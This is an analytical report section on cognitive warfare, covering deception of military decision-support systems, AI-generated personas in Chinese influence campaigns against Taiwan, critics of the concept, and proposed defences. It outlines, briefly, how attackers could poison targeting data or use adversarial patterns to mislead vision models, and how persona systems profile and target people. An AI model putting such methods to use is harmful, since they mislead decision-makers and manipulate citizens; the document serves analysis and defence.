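One approach to cognitive warfare is to manipulate the people on the opposing side. *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (Davitch, 2026) describes an enemy who floods an operations centre with true, false and irrelevant data, and hides among them one false item that confirms what the commander already believes. Forged orders or videos could set members of a unit against one another. Russian theorists have a related idea called reflexive control, which means giving an opponent reasons to make an apparently free choice that harms him.

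The other way is to target the decision support system. An opponent can put out decoys, send false position signals or alter a database entry, so that the software works correctly but on bad data. The opponent can also exploit the staff's trust in the system. One method is to cause obvious errors until the staff switch off a program that works. Another, used in the simulated attacks in the previous section, is to hold back a false label until trust is high.

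Faster decisions help the attacker because a deception has to last only until the decision is made. Suppose a staff takes 20 minutes on average to discover a planted report, with an equal chance of discovering it in each minute. If the report arrives at the start of a 60-minute targeting cycle, it has about a 5% chance of going undetected until the order to strike. If software cuts the cycle to 16.8 minutes, as in the example in the theory section, the chance rises to about 43%. Software could also help the defender by comparing sources. If it cut the average time to discovery to two minutes, the planted report would go undetected through the shorter cycle less than once in a thousand attempts.

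Faster software also repeats its errors. If a paint pattern made a vision model label buses as launchers, the model would repeat the mistake on every image of a bus with that pattern until somebody noticed, whereas a forged message may fool one officer once. Reviewers with only a minute or two for each target nomination are less likely to catch the mistake.

| Step in the argument | What supports it | How strong it is |
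|---|---|---|
| Hurried people rely more on a machine's advice | A small effect among pathologists, and mixed results in earlier experiments | Some evidence |
| A false record can get past software and several reviewers | The school in Minab, where the record was simply out of date | One investigated case |
| Opponents interfere with sensors and communications | Krewson reports that Russia jammed drone feeds and spoofed communications in Syria by 2015 | Reported practice |
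| An opponent can time a message for when an officer is tired or stressed | One experiment with 24 people, and a future that Krewson imagines with smartwatch data | Mostly inference |
| An opponent can plant a false record in a targeting system and so cause a wrong strike | The steps above, put together | Inference |

Krewson's main example of a changed decision is from Syria in 2013. After a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus, Russian media and diplomats spread doubts about who was responsible. The United States hesitated, then accepted a deal brokered by Russia instead of striking. Krewson attributes the hesitation to the Russian campaign. But Britain's Parliament had voted against joining the strikes, many members of Congress opposed them, and the deal was meant to remove Syria's chemical weapons without a war. President Obama might have made the same choice without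 the Russian campaign.

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose having software continuously observe and interpret events, within limits that people set, while people keep making the decisions. A staff would then be less likely to act on outdated information. But its members would also do less of the observing and interpreting, the stages an attacker would try to corrupt. If the software gave them a false account of events, they might have little knowledge of their own to check it against. Murray and colleagues argue from theory and do not test which effect is larger.

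### What investigators have observed

The most detailed evidence of intent comes from GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing. According to Defense One (2025), an institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the state runs, set up the company in 2010. Goldstein and Benson published nearly 400 pages of its internal papers through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Japan News' *Taiwan Alarmed by China's AI-Driven Election Interference* (2026), the papers describe a system that monitors online debate and identifies influential people. The system analyses their psychology, values and dialect, then generates a false persona likely to appeal to them and uses it to talk with them.

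The Record reports that the papers list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Fan (2025) reports in *China using AI vote meddling* that GoLaxy denied creating any "bot network or psychological profiling" and said it had done no work related to elections. Defense One found no public confirmation that the government controls the company directly, though the researchers say it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. A dossier on a politician is good evidence that somebody collected data, but it does not show that anybody sent the politician a tailored message or that such a message worked.

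Before Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026, researchers from Vanderbilt and the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab looked for the system in use. They found AI-generated personas that posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually adding pro-Beijing messages. Some posted only in business hours, so people may have been running them. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* reports that the researchers found no evidence of the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had been exploring. They may have missed such messages, because private messages are much harder to find than public posts.

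Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items from China in the first nine months of 2026, up 48% from a year earlier (The Straits Times' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026)). That is about 9,200 a day on an island of some 23 million people. The count does not measure how many people saw or believed the items, and better detection may account for part of the rise.

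It is also hard to establish who is responsible. By 16 November, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior officer said it was hard to determine whether the material came from China because the people behind it hide their locations (The Straits Times' *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026)).

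An older case shows why an election result is weak evidence that an influence campaign worked. In leaked recordings, a man whom Taiwanese security officials believe to be the director of a Chinese military research institute discusses the 2018 mayoral race in Kaohsiung with the head of a data company. Fan reports that the recordings implied a budget of 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for that race and the 2020 presidential election. Beijing's preferred candidate, Han Kuo-yu, unexpectedly won in Kaohsiung, then lost the presidential election by a wide margin. The company head also said that his firm's data on Taiwanese Facebook accounts would grow from 5.8 million accounts to 100 million, more than four times Taiwan's population. He may have been counting fake accounts or boasting to a customer.

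OpenAI can see how some operators of influence campaigns use its models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign about data centres that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators also used ChatGPT for clerical work, such as writing code to automate logins and tidying lists of usernames. In February, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives one China-linked campaign the lowest rating on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, because it stayed on a single platform.

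These cases are strong evidence that people connected to the Chinese state are trying to influence opinion and that AI makes the work cheaper. They do not show that any voter changed sides, and none involved a military staff deciding on a strike. Taiwanese researchers whom Hoffman cites concluded that China's campaigns had not been very effective. The persuasion trials in the previous section found much larger effects, but their participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a fake account first has to get somebody's attention. A successful secret operation might also leave no public trace, so the public record could understate what has happened.

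### The critics

Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg criticized NATO's concept of cognitive warfare in 2024 for "conceptual stretching", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design*. They have a good case, because if any means, audience and outcome can count as cognitive warfare, the term also covers election advertisements, drone jamming and bombing raids that frighten a commander.

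The idea is also old. In *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (2026), Matt Armstrong writes that the term "cognitive warfare" suggests a new development in war "that does not exist". On his blog, mountainrunner, he points to the Smith-Mundt Act, which Congress first considered in January 1945 and which gained support because people saw foreign disinformation as a danger to national security. NATO and Krewson concede that the practice is not new but argue that technology has given it more speed and reach. That claim is reasonable, but it can be true without there being a new kind of warfare.

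In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, US Army officer Cole Livieratos argues that what people now call cognitive warfare looks almost exactly like psychological operations against a conventional army. He argues that those operations failed to win lasting support because nobody could prove that they worked. Congress cut the military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015. Livieratos expects cognitive warfare to face the same problem. He writes that even an observer inside the enemy's command post could not tell whether a slow decision came from a deception, a bad organisation or something else.

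He is probably right about war, where nobody can see what the enemy would have done otherwise. In an exercise, organisers can send false messages to half the staffs, chosen at random, and compare their decisions with those of the rest. That would be a fair test of a defence, but it would not show how well an attack works on a foreign army.

A government could use the concept of cognitive warfare against its own people. Krewson writes that "every individual is a target" and that responding requires new thinking about the military's role in society. A government that took this literally would have a reason to monitor what its citizens read and correct what they believe. It might treat honest opposition to a war as the product of an enemy campaign, because the two can look the same online.

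The clearest examples of this danger come from China. Krewson reports that GoLaxy's system has operated inside the country, and OpenAI described the law-enforcement effort it uncovered as a sustained attempt to suppress dissent. In the United States, law and custom limit how far military and intelligence agencies can collect data on Americans or try to influence them. Green wants a much stronger defence against cognitive warfare but would keep those restrictions. Hoffman limits his proposals to the military's own operations and warns that calling the problem "warfare" would over-militarise it if the only targets were domestic audiences.

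In 2002 the Pentagon closed its new Office of Strategic Influence after an unproven allegation that it would plant false stories in foreign media. Livieratos cites a poll from the month the office closed in which 74% of Americans disapproved of the government using false stories.

### Defences and how to test them

US military doctrine still describes protection mainly in physical terms. Davitch, an Air Force colonel, proposes a 36-month programme for US forces in which staff would learn to look for evidence against their own beliefs and to argue the enemy's case. Before a deployment, a team playing the enemy would feed them false information during a 48-hour exercise. Davitch cites research in which even brief training reduced the effect of biases, but better general judgment is not the same as resistance to deliberate deception.

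Getting people to take the training seriously may be difficult. Krewson recalls that at a NATO event in 2023, most national representatives said their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it. An exercise that fooled them would probably convince them more than a lecture would.

One of Davitch's early measures is that 95% of personnel complete the training, which would show only that they attended. His later test, which is much better, measures whether a unit receiving false reports and deepfake orders can still move a target from detection to engagement without a break, excessive delay or serious error. But a good staff should sometimes interrupt that process. If 10 of 50 targets in an exercise were false, a unit that struck all 50 would be fast and uninterrupted but would strike ten false targets. A unit that halted engagement of eight of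 the false targets and four real ones would look slower but might be much safer. The organisers would need to count both the false targets struck and the real ones rejected, because training that makes people suspicious of everything also makes them reject true reports.

Giordano recommends permanent early-warning cells that combine behavioural science, data analysis and intelligence. Vanderbilt's researchers already use a tool that looks for differences between the language of people and of automated accounts. Such tools can produce many false alarms when fakes are rare. If 1% of 10,000 accounts are fake, a tool that flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real accounts would flag 90 fakes and 495 real accounts. A government that acted on every flag would mostly be acting against its own citizens, so it should investigate a warning before punishing anyone.

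Independent sources protect a strike decision more directly. Where time allows, an officer who receives an unexpected order can call the sender back on a different channel, and an analyst can check a label against a sensor that feeds another system. The attacker then has to corrupt both sources. The evidence for independent checks comes from a machine's ordinary mistakes, so their effectiveness against an enemy who expects and prepares for them is an inference.

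Green wants governments to treat the protection of personal data as part of national defence. Chinese state actors have already taken data from the US government's personnel office, the insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the hotel chain Marriott, and nobody can take those records back. He may overestimate how much the data help with persuasion, since tailoring messages to individuals added little in the large British trials. But personal records are still worth protecting, because an enemy can also use stolen ones to impersonate, blackmail or locate an officer.

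Physiological data are easier to protect because armed forces have collected less of them so far. Units can ban personal smartwatches from command posts. If software estimates an analyst's attention or fatigue, the unit could keep those estimates on her own workstation and delete them after each shift. An intruder would then find a few hours of data instead of several years.
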